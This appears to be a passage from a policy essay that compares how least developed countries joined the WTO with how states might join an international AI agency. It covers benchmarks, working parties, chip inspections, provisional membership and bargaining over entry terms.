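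Tonga, which joined in 2007, had only about 100,000 people but no such protection, because it was not on the United Nations' list. Waugh considers its concessions excessive even compared with those of Vanuatu and Nepal. They included short transition periods and a duty to consult foreign companies about new laws that might affect trade. New Zealand's trade minister said Tonga's deal would save New Zealand exporters $6 million in tariffs. Tonga's government, which collected over 40 per cent of its revenue at the border, would have to find that money elsewhere. But the government favoured very open trade, so outside pressure explains only part of the result.

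### The 2012 benchmarks

Ministers decided in 2011 that the guidelines should include numerical benchmarks. The least developed countries wanted to base these on the commitments of least developed countries that were original WTO members. Several developed countries preferred the stricter terms that recent entrants had accepted. The South Centre gives both sets of figures. The General Council adopted a compromise in the WTO's *Accession of Least-Developed Countries* (2012).

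| | Original least developed members | Recent entrants | 2012 benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average ceiling, farm goods | 79% | 32% | 50% |
| Average ceiling, other goods | 44% | 23% | 35% |
| Share of other goods with a ceiling | 48% | 100% | 95% |

The benchmarks for average tariffs are roughly halfway between the two positions. The last row is much closer to what the developed countries wanted. It matters a great deal because a government can set any tariff on a product with no ceiling. Tanzania, an original member, has ceilings on only 0.2 per cent of its non-farm products.

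Suppose an applicant has 1,000 non-farm products in its tariff schedule. It may leave 50 without a ceiling, and the ceilings on the other 950 must average 35 per cent. If it accepts a ceiling of 20 per cent on 500 of them, the ceilings on the remaining 450 can average about 52 per cent. An applicant that puts ceilings on more than 95 per cent of its products can negotiate a higher average and take up to ten years to phase in the ceilings on a tenth of them.

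The addendum sets no numerical limit for services. An applicant need not make commitments in sectors "beyond those that have been committed by existing WTO LDC Members", or in sectors that do not match its development needs. The first limit could be very weak if it allows requests in any sector that at least one such member has opened, because recent entrants count as existing members.

Only applicants on the United Nations' list of least developed countries can invoke the benchmarks. The benchmarks therefore cover Ethiopia but not Uzbekistan, and they would not have covered Tonga. Even applicants on the list cannot enforce them through WTO dispute settlement, because only members can bring disputes. An applicant can ask the working party's chair or the committee on least developed countries for help, but neither can overrule a member.

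The addendum also preserves the bilateral talks, in which members can still negotiate the tariff ceiling on any product that interests them. The benchmarks set no minimum or maximum for an individual country. The least developed countries had proposed replacing the bilateral talks with a single multilateral negotiation, but the United States reportedly objected to taking the "negotiations out of the negotiations". In the model of Bond and colleagues, a joint negotiation would have left applicants worse off. But the least developed countries' proposal would have let members depart from the benchmarks only in exceptional cases, which might well have protected these countries better.

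### Terms and waiting times since 2012

The benchmarks were less demanding than the average terms of recent entrants, so they should have helped later applicants. But Our World Is Not for Sale, a network of campaign groups, warned in its *OWINFS letter on New Guidelines for LDC Accession, July 24, 2012* (2012) that they were stricter in some areas than earlier deals. The warning was wrong about average tariffs but had some basis for transition periods. Nepal had an average of almost three years to phase in its tariff ceilings, while the average under the benchmarks would be at most one year unless an applicant negotiated more.

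Yemen joined the WTO in June 2014. Its trade minister complained of "maverick and unreasonable demands", according to Social Watch's *Trade*. Developed countries had wanted some tariffs at zero, and advisers had suggested an average of 5 per cent on a range of products. Neither proposal broke the benchmarks, because they apply only to the average for the whole tariff schedule.

The WTO reported that Timor-Leste, which, like Comoros, joined in August 2024, also decided to enter a pact that abolishes tariffs on information technology and was the first least developed country to join an initiative on the regulation of services. Members could not require Timor-Leste to make these extra commitments. Its government may have made them to signal openness or to win goodwill.

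Comoros waited almost 17 years, more than twice as long as Timor-Leste. Timor-Leste's wait lasted less than eight years from December 2016, when it became an observer in order to negotiate, according to its government's *Timor-Leste Post-Accession Vision and Strategy 2024-2031*. The two countries averaged a little over 12 years, barely less than the average of 12 and a half years for the nine least developed countries before them. Two countries are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

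Freight News reports that Comoros had no working party meeting for the first nine years, partly because it took six years to submit its memorandum. The remaining negotiations took about seven years, much like Timor-Leste's. Limits on what members may ask of applicants cannot shorten the period before negotiations begin. Technical help with the memorandum might, and the addendum requires the Secretariat to draw up a plan of assistance for each applicant.

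### The dispute over limits

Oxfam's *Make Extortion History* accuses members of extorting as many concessions as they can, which leaves some of the poorest countries with heavier obligations than the richest. *The WTO Accession Process* (Grammling 2009) proposes abolishing bilateral talks and WTO-plus obligations, and points out that a poor country that gives up its tariffs on entry has nothing left to trade in later negotiations.

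Grynberg and Joy think special rules for the least developed countries miss the real problem, which is that members judge an applicant's laws while pursuing their own interests. They would have independent experts decide whether those laws comply with WTO rules, and would let only an applicant's main suppliers negotiate over tariffs. The tariff rule would have excluded the United States from most of Vanuatu's tariff talks and also protected Tonga. But they don't expect members to give up a process that benefits them.

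Defenders reply that demanding terms help poor countries reform. The European Commission (2011) expected accession to make a lasting contribution to reform in Vanuatu, and there is some evidence that countries trade more after a rigorous accession. Vanuatu also had laws that needed changing, including one its government had used to ban imports of chicken and biscuits at short notice. Fiji retaliated by banning kava, a root Vanuatu exports for making a traditional drink. In the accession talks, Vanuatu promised to review the law.

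Other reforms achieved less. Vanuatu ended a monopoly on rice imports and issued 26 licences in 1999, but one trader still handled all the imports because the Australian exporter would not sell to small buyers, and prices did not change. The case for some demands is also much stronger than for others. A rule against sudden import bans protects Vanuatu's own shops and consumers, whereas a tariff ceiling of 25 per cent would mainly have made it harder for the government to pay for repairs after a cyclone.

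Another defence of demanding terms is that exceptions weaken rules meant for everyone. The 2012 addendum itself calls comprehensive tariff ceilings a "fundamental objective" of the trading system. Exceptions for very small economies do negligible direct damage, so this argument depends on larger applicants claiming the same treatment. A fixed list of eligible countries largely prevents that, since neither China nor Russia could have claimed to be on it.

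The South Centre warned that members might also treat the benchmarks as a minimum for everyone else, asking other applicants for more and existing members to match them in future trade rounds. The Third World Network reported that when the General Council adopted the addendum, a group of developing countries took note of the chair's assurance that it would apply only to applicants from the list and would not reduce existing members' flexibility. The chair gave no such assurance to applicants outside the list.

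## What an AI agency could take from the working party

No AI body seems to have bargained with an applicant the way WTO members bargained with Vanuatu. Most of these bodies require so little of their members that there is hardly anything to bargain over. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that governments have kept the main decisions about AI for themselves, and that their international commitments are soft law, which does not legally bind them.

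### How states join AI bodies now

The newest body is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). According to Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, Article 10 of the treaty opens membership to all states and names no criteria. A state that did not sign at the start applies to the organisation's Council for approval.

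The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those could admit a state against the wishes of the other eight. The WTO's two-thirds rule, which counts absent members too, would require 26 votes. (Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, but two-thirds of a quorum of 20 is 14.)

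Magliveras worries more about the organisation's first months, because the treaty takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, two make a quorum, so two governments could approve applications and write rules of procedure for everyone who ratifies later, including countries that signed in Shanghai.

Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Dominica on the 30th, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Viet Nam, Georgia and Tanzania on the 31st, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. On 9 November the ministry's spokesman put the number of founding members at 38, Yicai reported. (The two rounds of signatures add up to 37, unless the original 29 did not include China.)

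China was the first to ratify. The standing committee of its legislature approved the treaty on 6 November, according to the text Xinhua published. Russia's government has also accepted it, the Russian news site Vesti reported on 18 November, and its foreign ministry is to notify China.

Iran signed on to WAICO about a year after China proposed it, while Iran's WTO application is thirty years old. WAICO can admit members much more quickly because they promise and give up very little, so their governments don't need much examination. Magliveras lists its functions as matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, helping members build their own capacity, coordinating standards and encouraging open-source work, all for civilian purposes only. Members pay yearly dues and can leave with a year's notice.

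An article on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog proposes a WAICO that could harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. If members ever gave WAICO these powers, the powers would have to be applied to governments that had joined without any check on whether they could comply.

The Global Partnership on AI, which fifteen founding members launched in 2020, is more selective. It partnered with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in 2024, and its members are now 46 countries and the European Union. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* sets out three conditions for joining. A country must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate experts. Members must keep meeting these conditions and pay €20,000 a year.

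An applicant first emails the partnership's secretariat. If its case looks promising, it fills in a form, which goes to the members unedited. The applicant may attend meetings while the members consider its application. They decide by consensus, so any one member can keep an applicant out, as in the WTO, but the published procedure has no step in which each member presents its own list of demands. Saudi Arabia is a member, so the others seem to read the human-rights condition broadly.

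Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the entry rules of fifteen AI bodies and agreements in June 2026.

| Entry rule | Number | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Open to all states | 4 | WAICO, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics |
| Shared values | 4 | Global Partnership on AI, Council of Europe's AI convention |
| Club | 3 | The Bletchley and Seoul summits, the BRICS statement |
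| Region | 3 | EU AI Act, African Union strategy |
| Capability | 1 | OECD AI Principles |

The classification is rough. Guey and colleagues chose fifteen prominent cases from more than a hundred, and they did not test whether other people would classify them the same way. Their results include "club", which is not one of the four entry rules they define. The Global Partnership could also count as capability-gated, since it requires expertise. Several of the fifteen are declarations or laws, which no state applies to join. They classified WAICO based on what China had announced, because the treaty did not exist yet.

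Guey and colleagues also scored each case on its aims, adding points for an emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting them for rights and safety. The four bodies open to all states scored between 0 and 2, while the four that require shared values scored between −1.5 and −1. The scoring method accounts for part of that difference, because the required values are mainly human rights and democracy, and an emphasis on rights lowers the score.

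WAICO was predicted to impose no political condition on members, to consist mostly of developing countries, and to have few members that belong to the Global Partnership. Article 10 of the WAICO treaty bears out the first prediction. On the second, CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) describes the original signatories as countries of the Global South, although Russia and Serbia were among them. The third is still open, but Brazil and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership and have signed the WAICO treaty, so governments do not have to choose between the two.

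The study has no category for terms that each applicant negotiates separately, as in WTO accession, and none of its fifteen cases obviously needs one.

### Open entry, standard terms and negotiated terms

An agency with binding rules could copy WAICO and admit any state that ratifies its treaty. It could also write one set of standard terms and admit states that show they can meet them, or it could negotiate terms with each applicant, as the WTO does.

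Open entry is the fastest way to admit states, and it would probably be enough for most countries, because a state with few advanced chips cannot break a limit on large training runs. But a state might have the chips and no law that lets its government stop a private company from using them. That state could ratify the limit in good faith and be unable to keep it.

Open entry has one advantage for an AI agency that it lacks in trade. If the treaty gives inspectors a right of access, they get it on the day a state joins. Under the WTO's procedure, they would have to wait years for the state to finish negotiating, which is when members would most want to know what it was doing.

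**Standard terms** put the same obligations on founders and late joiners. Several groups have drafted texts that could supply such terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a complete example treaty with a commentary and a plan for introducing it in stages. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers similar provisions with historical precedents. Its drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and mean it as an illustration.

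Founders using such a text would still have to agree on its contents. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found disagreements as well as common ground. A text that everyone can accept may also be weak. The Council of Europe's AI convention binds the states that ratify it, but its negotiators made trade-offs to reach consensus, according to a 2026 report from GPPi, a research institute in Berlin. Even so, Magliveras writes that fewer than half of the eligible states have signed it and none has ratified it.

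A rule can be the same for every country and still allow for differences between them, which answers another objection to standard terms, that identical words can place very different burdens on different countries. WAICO will base each member's dues on its class in the Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes and another for the least developed countries. An AI agency could scale inspections in a similar way. If the rule were one day of inspection a year for every 1,000 advanced chips, a country with 5,000 chips would get five days and one with 400,000 would get 400, whether they were founders or new members.

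Negotiated terms can deal with circumstances that the drafters of a standard text did not foresee. Suppose an applicant's army owns the country's largest data centre, and the treaty covers only civilian sites. The members could admit the state and ignore the data centre, keep the state out, or negotiate. But the WTO's record shows that negotiation can also bring in other issues. Members have made demands on a tiny country that were really meant for the next applicant, and a border dispute entered the talks in the last month of a nineteen-year accession.

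The WTO also has a reason for separate negotiations that an AI agency would mostly lack. Its members sell different products, so each has its own requests to make. A limit on dangerous training runs protects all members in much the same way, and Japan has no need of a different limit from Canada's. The agency could therefore do without most of the bilateral track. (Access to chips or to models is an exception, since the members that sell them have commercial interests of their own.)

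The most promising approach is probably to set standard terms for the limits and negotiate only how and when an applicant will implement them. This would keep the working party's most useful function, finding out whether a government can do what it is about to promise.

Founders may want stricter terms for applicants they trust less. They could write the reason for their distrust into a general rule. For example, any state that had concealed a data centre might have to accept twice the normal number of inspections for five years. This would answer much of Qin's complaint about China's protocol, because the rule would state the reason for the different treatment and would also apply to a founder that had concealed a data centre.

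### What an AI working party would examine

Nobody seems to have published a design for an AI working party, so this sketch is an inference from WTO practice. A government applying to the WTO begins by submitting a memorandum that describes its whole trade policy. An applicant to the AI agency would submit a memorandum that describes everything affecting the training of large AI models on its territory.

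| Subject | What the memorandum would cover | A possible commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Data centres above a set size, with their chips, owners and power supply | Register new sites before they open |
| Developers | Companies, universities, state bodies and military laboratories able to train large models | License all of them by a set date |
| Large training runs | Runs above the treaty's threshold in recent years, and those planned | Notify the agency 60 days before a run |
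| Domestic law | Who may enter a site, stop a run and punish false reports | Pass an inspection law before joining |

Members would then send questions. Suppose a member has noticed a new site that draws 75 megawatts in a province where the applicant reports no large data centre. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the site could run about 50,000 chips. The member could ask who owns the site and what it is for.

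A short calculation shows why the number of chips matters so much. The amount of computation in a training run is roughly

*C* = *N* × *P* × *u* × *t*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *P* the number of operations each can perform per second, *u* the share of that speed the run achieves in practice, and *t* the length of the run in seconds. Take 50,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieve 40 per cent of that. Together they perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 1.6 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. If the treaty's threshold were 10²⁶ operations, the site would pass it in about 58 days.

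The working party can use the same formula to work out how accurate the applicant's figures need to be. With 10,000 undeclared chips of the same type, a secret run would take about 290 days to reach the threshold. Inspectors who visit every six months would have a fair chance of finding it before it got there, provided they knew where to look. With 50,000 undeclared chips, the run could start and finish between two visits.

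These figures would soon be out of date, because chips are getting faster and developers are learning to train equally capable models with less computation. The threshold therefore needs regular revision, and a state that joins later should accept the procedure for revising it along with the current number. Otherwise, states that joined in different years would be held to different thresholds.

An AI agency's working party could include commitment paragraphs in its report, as WTO working parties do. China's record suggests that these commitments should cover things outsiders can observe. A promise to "exercise responsible control over developers" would be hard to verify, like China's promise to stay out of the commercial decisions of state-owned firms. It would be much easier to check a promise that every site above 10 megawatts will have a power meter inspectors can read by 1 July 2028.

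**Transition periods** require more caution in AI than in trade. Russia kept its local-content programme for cars until 2018, and the harm to foreign parts makers ended when the programme did. But if a state were allowed to train a dangerous model during its transition period, the model would still exist afterwards, and others could copy it. The agency might give an applicant two years to set up a licensing office or train its own inspectors, but it should want the limit on model training to apply from the first day.

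After admitting a state, an AI agency would review whether it had kept its commitments. To avoid the weaknesses of China's yearly review at the WTO, the agency could base its reviews on its inspectors' findings and decide by majority vote whether the state had complied. It could also lift any special inspections after three reviews in a row without a serious breach, which would be a better reason to end them than a date fixed fifteen years in advance, as in China's protocol.

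### When written answers are not enough

WTO members can easily check one another's tariffs, since a foreign exporter who is charged too much at the border will complain. Subsidies are harder to detect, as China's record shows. A secret training run is harder still, because no foreign firm is charged anything that would prompt it to complain.

Question-and-answer rounds of the WTO kind would therefore mostly test whether an applicant's account is consistent. The agency would need evidence that does not come from the applicant to find out whether the account is true. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has an appendix on ways to locate existing AI chips and bring them under monitoring. This is hardest to do with states that join late. The founders can start counting chips when they sign, but a state that applies five years later may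 have been buying them all that time without reporting to anyone.

The agency could begin by checking the applicant's memorandum against chipmakers' sales records. If an applicant declared 60,000 advanced chips but the records showed 75,000 sold to buyers on its territory, the government would have to account for the other 15,000, some of which may have broken down or gone to another country. Inspectors could then visit a sample of the declared sites and compare the chips there, and the electricity they use, with the memorandum. These checks would miss chips that the country had made itself or smuggled in, so a state with its own chip factories would need closer inspection than one that imports all its chips.

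Such checks fit badly with WTO working parties, because any member may join one and see all the applicant's answers. That does little damage when the answers concern import licences, but it could do much more when they concern the location and security of a country's largest data centres, particularly if its rivals are members. The agency would probably have to let its own inspectors see the details and give member governments only the conclusions.

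Its staff would then have much more power than the WTO's Secretariat, which drafts reports but does not judge whether an applicant is telling the truth. Founders would have to trust the staff's judgement about a rival, and some would want to send their own inspectors. Grynberg and Joy foresaw the same obstacle to their plan for independent experts at the WTO.

Before it joins, an applicant has no duty to let inspectors in. A government might reasonably refuse to open its most sensitive sites to an organisation that could still reject it, and members might reasonably refuse to admit a state whose sites nobody had seen. One solution is to inspect in steps, starting with company records and ordinary commercial sites and leaving the most sensitive sites until the other terms are settled. Another is to admit the state provisionally, so that it has rights as well as duties when the inspectors arrive.

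### Deadlines and provisional membership

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A state that applied to an AI agency today and moved as fast as the Kyrgyz Republic, the quickest WTO applicant so far, would join in August 2029. At the average WTO pace, it would join in mid-2037.

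The forecast may be wrong, but it would have to be too early by most of a decade for the WTO's average pace of accession to be acceptable. It also depends on there being no deliberate slowdown, which an agency would cause by enforcing limits on training. If the founders kept to their limits, the pace of AI development would depend mainly on the states outside the agency. The next model from a capable state that was still negotiating would then matter most.

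Even busy WTO working parties are slow. Uzbekistan's has recently met about twice a year. In the six months between meetings, an applicant could build a data centre or complete a training run, which would make the memorandum out of date before members had read the replies to their questions. An AI working party would need a register that the applicant updates every month, and officials who work on the application between meetings.

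Firm deadlines could reduce delays. The agency might give members 30 days to ask questions and the applicant 30 days to answer. If there was no consensus six months after the chair received a complete memorandum, the chair would put the report to a vote. A member that did nothing would then lose its chance to object.

A deadline puts pressure on the side that loses when time runs out, and China's 1994 deadline put pressure only on China. An AI agency's deadlines should therefore end in a decision that members cannot avoid. An applicant could abuse this rule by giving vague answers and waiting, so the clock should stop whenever the agency's staff find an answer incomplete. Deadlines also cannot make a parliament pass an inspection law.

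Provisional membership deals with that problem by having a state accept basic inspections and the AI agency's limit on training at once. The working party would then examine the state's laws and settle the remaining terms, while the state took part in meetings without a vote.

The GATT offers several precedents for provisional arrangements. It never formally took effect as a treaty. Its founders applied it from 1948 until the WTO replaced it, under a "protocol of provisional application" that let them keep some existing laws that conflicted with it. The GATT also admitted some countries provisionally while they negotiated their full terms. Switzerland agreed on provisional entry in 1958 and became a full member in 1966. Newly independent states could apply the GATT in practice while they decided whether to join, and Vanuatu did so until that status expired.

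Provisional membership can last for decades. Tunisia agreed on provisional entry in 1959 and did not become a full member until 1990. The other members repeatedly extended the arrangement, presumably because it worked well enough for trade. An AI agency might be less comfortable with a state that accepted the basic limit but went thirty years without a proper inspection law. It could limit provisional membership to two years and allow one extension by a two-thirds vote.

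The threat of a lapse would be weak, however, if the members wanted the state inside more than the state wanted to be there. The agency could make full membership more valuable, for instance by reserving votes and inspection posts for full members. It could also keep the provisional obligations in force until the state formally withdrew, with a notice period like the year WAICO requires. Inspectors would then have some time to find out what a departing state was preparing to do.

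Provisional entry would still require some domestic law. A government cannot let foreign inspectors into a private company's data centre just by signing a declaration, unless its law already allows this. An applicant could first pass a short act that gives inspectors access and lets a minister suspend a training run, and leave licensing, penalties and appeals until full accession. Members could publish a model act, so that the working party would only have to review an applicant's changes to it.

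## What a late joiner could expect to pay or be paid

A government that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres will want something in return. A state that joins the WTO gets lower tariffs, which members can refuse to outsiders. An AI agency's main benefit is protection from dangerous models, which outsiders also enjoy as long as members keep to their limits. To give a state a reason to join, members would have to reserve some other benefit for themselves, most obviously advanced chips, access to their best models or entry to their markets.

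### Inducements in the early proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for using trade in this way. An International AI Organization would certify states that had put minimum safety standards into law and could enforce them. Certified states would refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified states, and could stop selling those states chips and models. Aviation already works roughly like this. ICAO audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if that supervision falls short.

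In a stronger version of the plan, a state must write the trade restrictions into its own law before it gets a certificate. Governments usually find it hard to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather others did it. Restrictions already in law apply unless a government lifts them. But Trager and colleagues accept that the arrangement might collapse if one large market left.

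The import restriction looks less practical now than it did in 2023. Engineers and programmers use AI in so much of their work that a customs officer could hardly tell whether a lamp's designers had used a model from an uncertified state. Members could more easily restrict chips, or AI services that foreign companies sell openly.

Most states outside the agency would probably be WTO members, so they could challenge these restrictions under the trade rules. Trager and colleagues expect the exceptions for health and security to cover the restrictions. A WTO panel might still ask how much a restriction contributes to its aim and whether a milder one would achieve it. A ban that outsiders can easily get around would be harder to defend.

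*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists import restrictions and some gentler inducements to join. Members could get computing power, money and technical help, as well as access to AI systems, which a public-private body might build or buy for them. But a model capable enough to make joining worthwhile may also be capable enough to misuse.

In a later paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only states certified by an international agency could import state-of-the-art chips. The members would start with a registry that gives every chip a unique number, then add random audits. Belfield thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear goods because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of equipment on the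 main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59. The plan assumes that the best models will keep needing huge numbers of chips, and Belfield admits that it would make much less sense otherwise.

No such arrangement exists yet. Scholefield and colleagues found the same few inducements in proposals made since 2023, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats a treaty body with inspectors as one scenario among four. The closest existing system is US export controls, which withhold chips mainly from geopolitical rivals, whatever their safety rules. The EU's AI Act keeps systems out of the European market if they don't comply, regardless of which country they come from. WAICO, the organisation China founded, offers help with AI on easy terms, so a state that refuses to join a stricter agency may be able to turn to WAICO instead.

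### What outsiders can get anyway

Smugglers move chips in large numbers, even though chips are physical objects and only a few companies make the best ones. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's computing power. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier given a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range starting at 10,000.

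Trade statistics suggest that one smuggling route to China runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap, though the figures don't prove that all of it was smuggled.

Some buyers can get chips without moving them across a border. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified at least two Californian customers of Nvidia with Chinese owners. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reported that some such firms had leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia. An agency that checked only the country of delivery would miss such buyers.

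It would also depend on whether chipmakers were willing to turn customers away. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that in November 2026 fifteen specialists in security and AI policy asked the US Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after evidence emerged that they were diverting chips to China.

The controls still have a large effect. Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 14 per cent of the 20 million it gives for the leading chip designers. Its figure is higher partly because it includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries.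 China's own production does not fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A legal supply of chips would therefore be worth a great deal to China, despite the smuggling.

Access to models is much harder to withhold. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without asking the developer and train it further. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than creating one. Members could forbid their own companies to publish such models, but Chinese companies already publish some of the best. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

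A company can imitate a stronger closed model through distillation, which means sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that developers may find it hard to protect a widely used model from this. A developer can block customers in a particular country, but those customers can go through a front company in a member state.

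What members withhold also loses value over time, so the agency would mostly offer its members a head start. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a state with a tenth of the members' computing power could train a model as good as theirs about two years later, or sooner with distillation.

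### Who pays whom

The bargaining model of Bond and colleagues can show how these benefits and leaks might affect the terms of entry. The numbers below are invented, and the model was not designed for AI. It has three members, which must all agree and get the same payment. The applicant then keeps half of the surplus, and the members share the other half.

Let *a* be the applicant's own gain from joining, before any payment, and *m* each member's own gain. The surplus is *a* + 3*m*. If the applicant pays each member *z*, it keeps *a* − 3*z*, which must equal half the surplus:

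*a* − 3*z* = (*a* + 3*m*) ÷ 2, so *z* = (*a* − 3*m*) ÷ 6.

A negative *z* means that the members pay the applicant.

| Applicant | *a* | *m* | Surplus | Applicant's final gain | Each member's final gain | Payment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 20 | 120 | 60 | 20 | None |
| Harmful if it stays out | 60 | 40 | 180 | 90 | 30 | Each member pays 10 |
| Dependent on members' chips | 120 | 20 | 180 | 90 | 30 | Applicant pays each member 10 |
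| Both harmful and dependent | 120 | 40 | 240 | 120 | 40 | None |

In the first row, the applicant's own gain is already half the surplus. In the second, each member would lose 20 if the applicant stayed out, so each gains 40 instead of 20 from its entry. The applicant can ask for half of the members' combined extra gain of 60. In the third, the applicant gets chips worth another 60 to it by joining, and the members can ask for half of that.

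The last row shows how a chip ban could help the members. If a harmful outsider would also lose 60 by going without the members' chips, the two effects cancel and nobody pays. If smuggling and open-weight models make up for half of that loss, the applicant's gain from joining falls from 120 to 90, *z* becomes (90 − 120) ÷ 6, or −5, and each member pays 5. For every 10 that an outsider can get without joining, the net payment moves 5 in its favour.

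These results depend heavily on the rule that every member gets or pays the same. Without it, the harmful applicant in the second row would bargain with one member after another and get an eighth of the surplus, or 22.5. Since its own gain is 60, it would pay the members 37.5 in total, despite the harm it could do. If all the parties negotiated together instead, each would get 45, so the applicant would pay each member 5. An AI agency would have no equivalent of the MFN rule unless its founders wrote one.

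The members would not be equal either. If one member is home to the companies that design nearly all the advanced chips, it could bargain over chips on its own and ask for favours it need not share with the others. The model also assumes that everyone keeps the agreement, but a state might take its payment and leave the agency two years later.

The harm to members is also fixed in the model, but a real government could increase it by building another data centre before the talks. Paying states to join therefore rewards the behaviour the agency exists to prevent. In the second row, each member still gains 30 from admitting the applicant. But if three other states that would have joined for nothing see the deal and hold out until each member pays them 10 as well, those payments cancel the gain.

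### A rival AI power

The harmful applicant in the example most resembles a large state that can train advanced models without the members' help. If the United States and its allies founded the agency, that state would be China. China has few chips by American standards, but probably enough to matter. One per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate is 28,000 H100-equivalents, which would reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 103 days at the chip speed and efficiency assumed earlier.

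A late joiner whose membership the others badly wanted could expect them to pay it, or at least to ask for very little. It would be unlikely to accept inspections that the founders did not accept themselves. The EU seems to have softened its demands in Russia's WTO accession talks to get Russia to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, and the agency's members would want a limit on dangerous models at least as much as the EU wanted that ratification.

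Members would find it hard to choose what to offer the rival. It would most want chips, but those would make it more dangerous if it later left. Members could instead rent it computing power in their own data centres and cut off access if it broke the rules. They could also lift restrictions on its companies or give it a larger say in running the agency. Trager and colleagues point out that the IAEA reserves seats on its board for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and an AI agency could do the same.

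The rival might well get better terms by waiting. While the members keep to their limits, it can catch up with or pass them, and the harm it could do by staying out grows. Huawei's shrinking share of the world's computing power weakens the rival's position, but the falling cost of training matters more if the members are worried about the rival crossing a fixed danger line. The members therefore have more reason to hurry than the applicant does. Scholefield and colleagues want both the United States and China in their proposed treaty from the beginning, which would make this accession unnecessary.

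If the members do pay, they should spread the payment over several years and make each installment depend on inspections. The new member would then have less reason to take the money and leave. Inspections would also discourage imitators, because a state that was bluffing about its capabilities would have to show inspectors what it had.

### A state that hosts large data centres

A country can have hundreds of thousands of advanced chips without a single company that trains frontier models. Foreign firms build data centres there because land and power are cheap, then rent out the computing. Such a country resembles the dependent applicant in the example, because its data-centre business needs a new generation of chips every few years and the members can stop the supply.

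A late joiner that hosts data centres would probably have to accept extra obligations, many of them meant to keep chips and computing power from reaching users outside the agency's rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests reports on who uses exported chips, inspections of major buyers, and identifiers that show whether chips have reached their declared destination. Trager and colleagues would license any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and forbid it to serve unlicensed AI developers. A founder might accept these rules too, but members could ask the late joiner for more, such as a check on every chip that leaves the country or a ban on renting to companies from states outside the agency. If a host with 100,000 chips rents 30,000 of them to such companies, the ban would leave it without customers for 30% of its chips.

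A working party would probably also make extra demands about military sites. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because AI laws often exempt them and governments often do not publish the rules that apply instead. The working party would face the same gap, and might refuse to accept a national licensing law until the government promised to register military data centres as well.

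A country that hosts data centres has good reason to join early. Data-centre companies want a secure chip supply, so they would favour a member country. If a neighbour joins first, the next projects may go there. Because companies can build elsewhere, a single host that holds out has little power over the members, and they have little reason to pay it to join.

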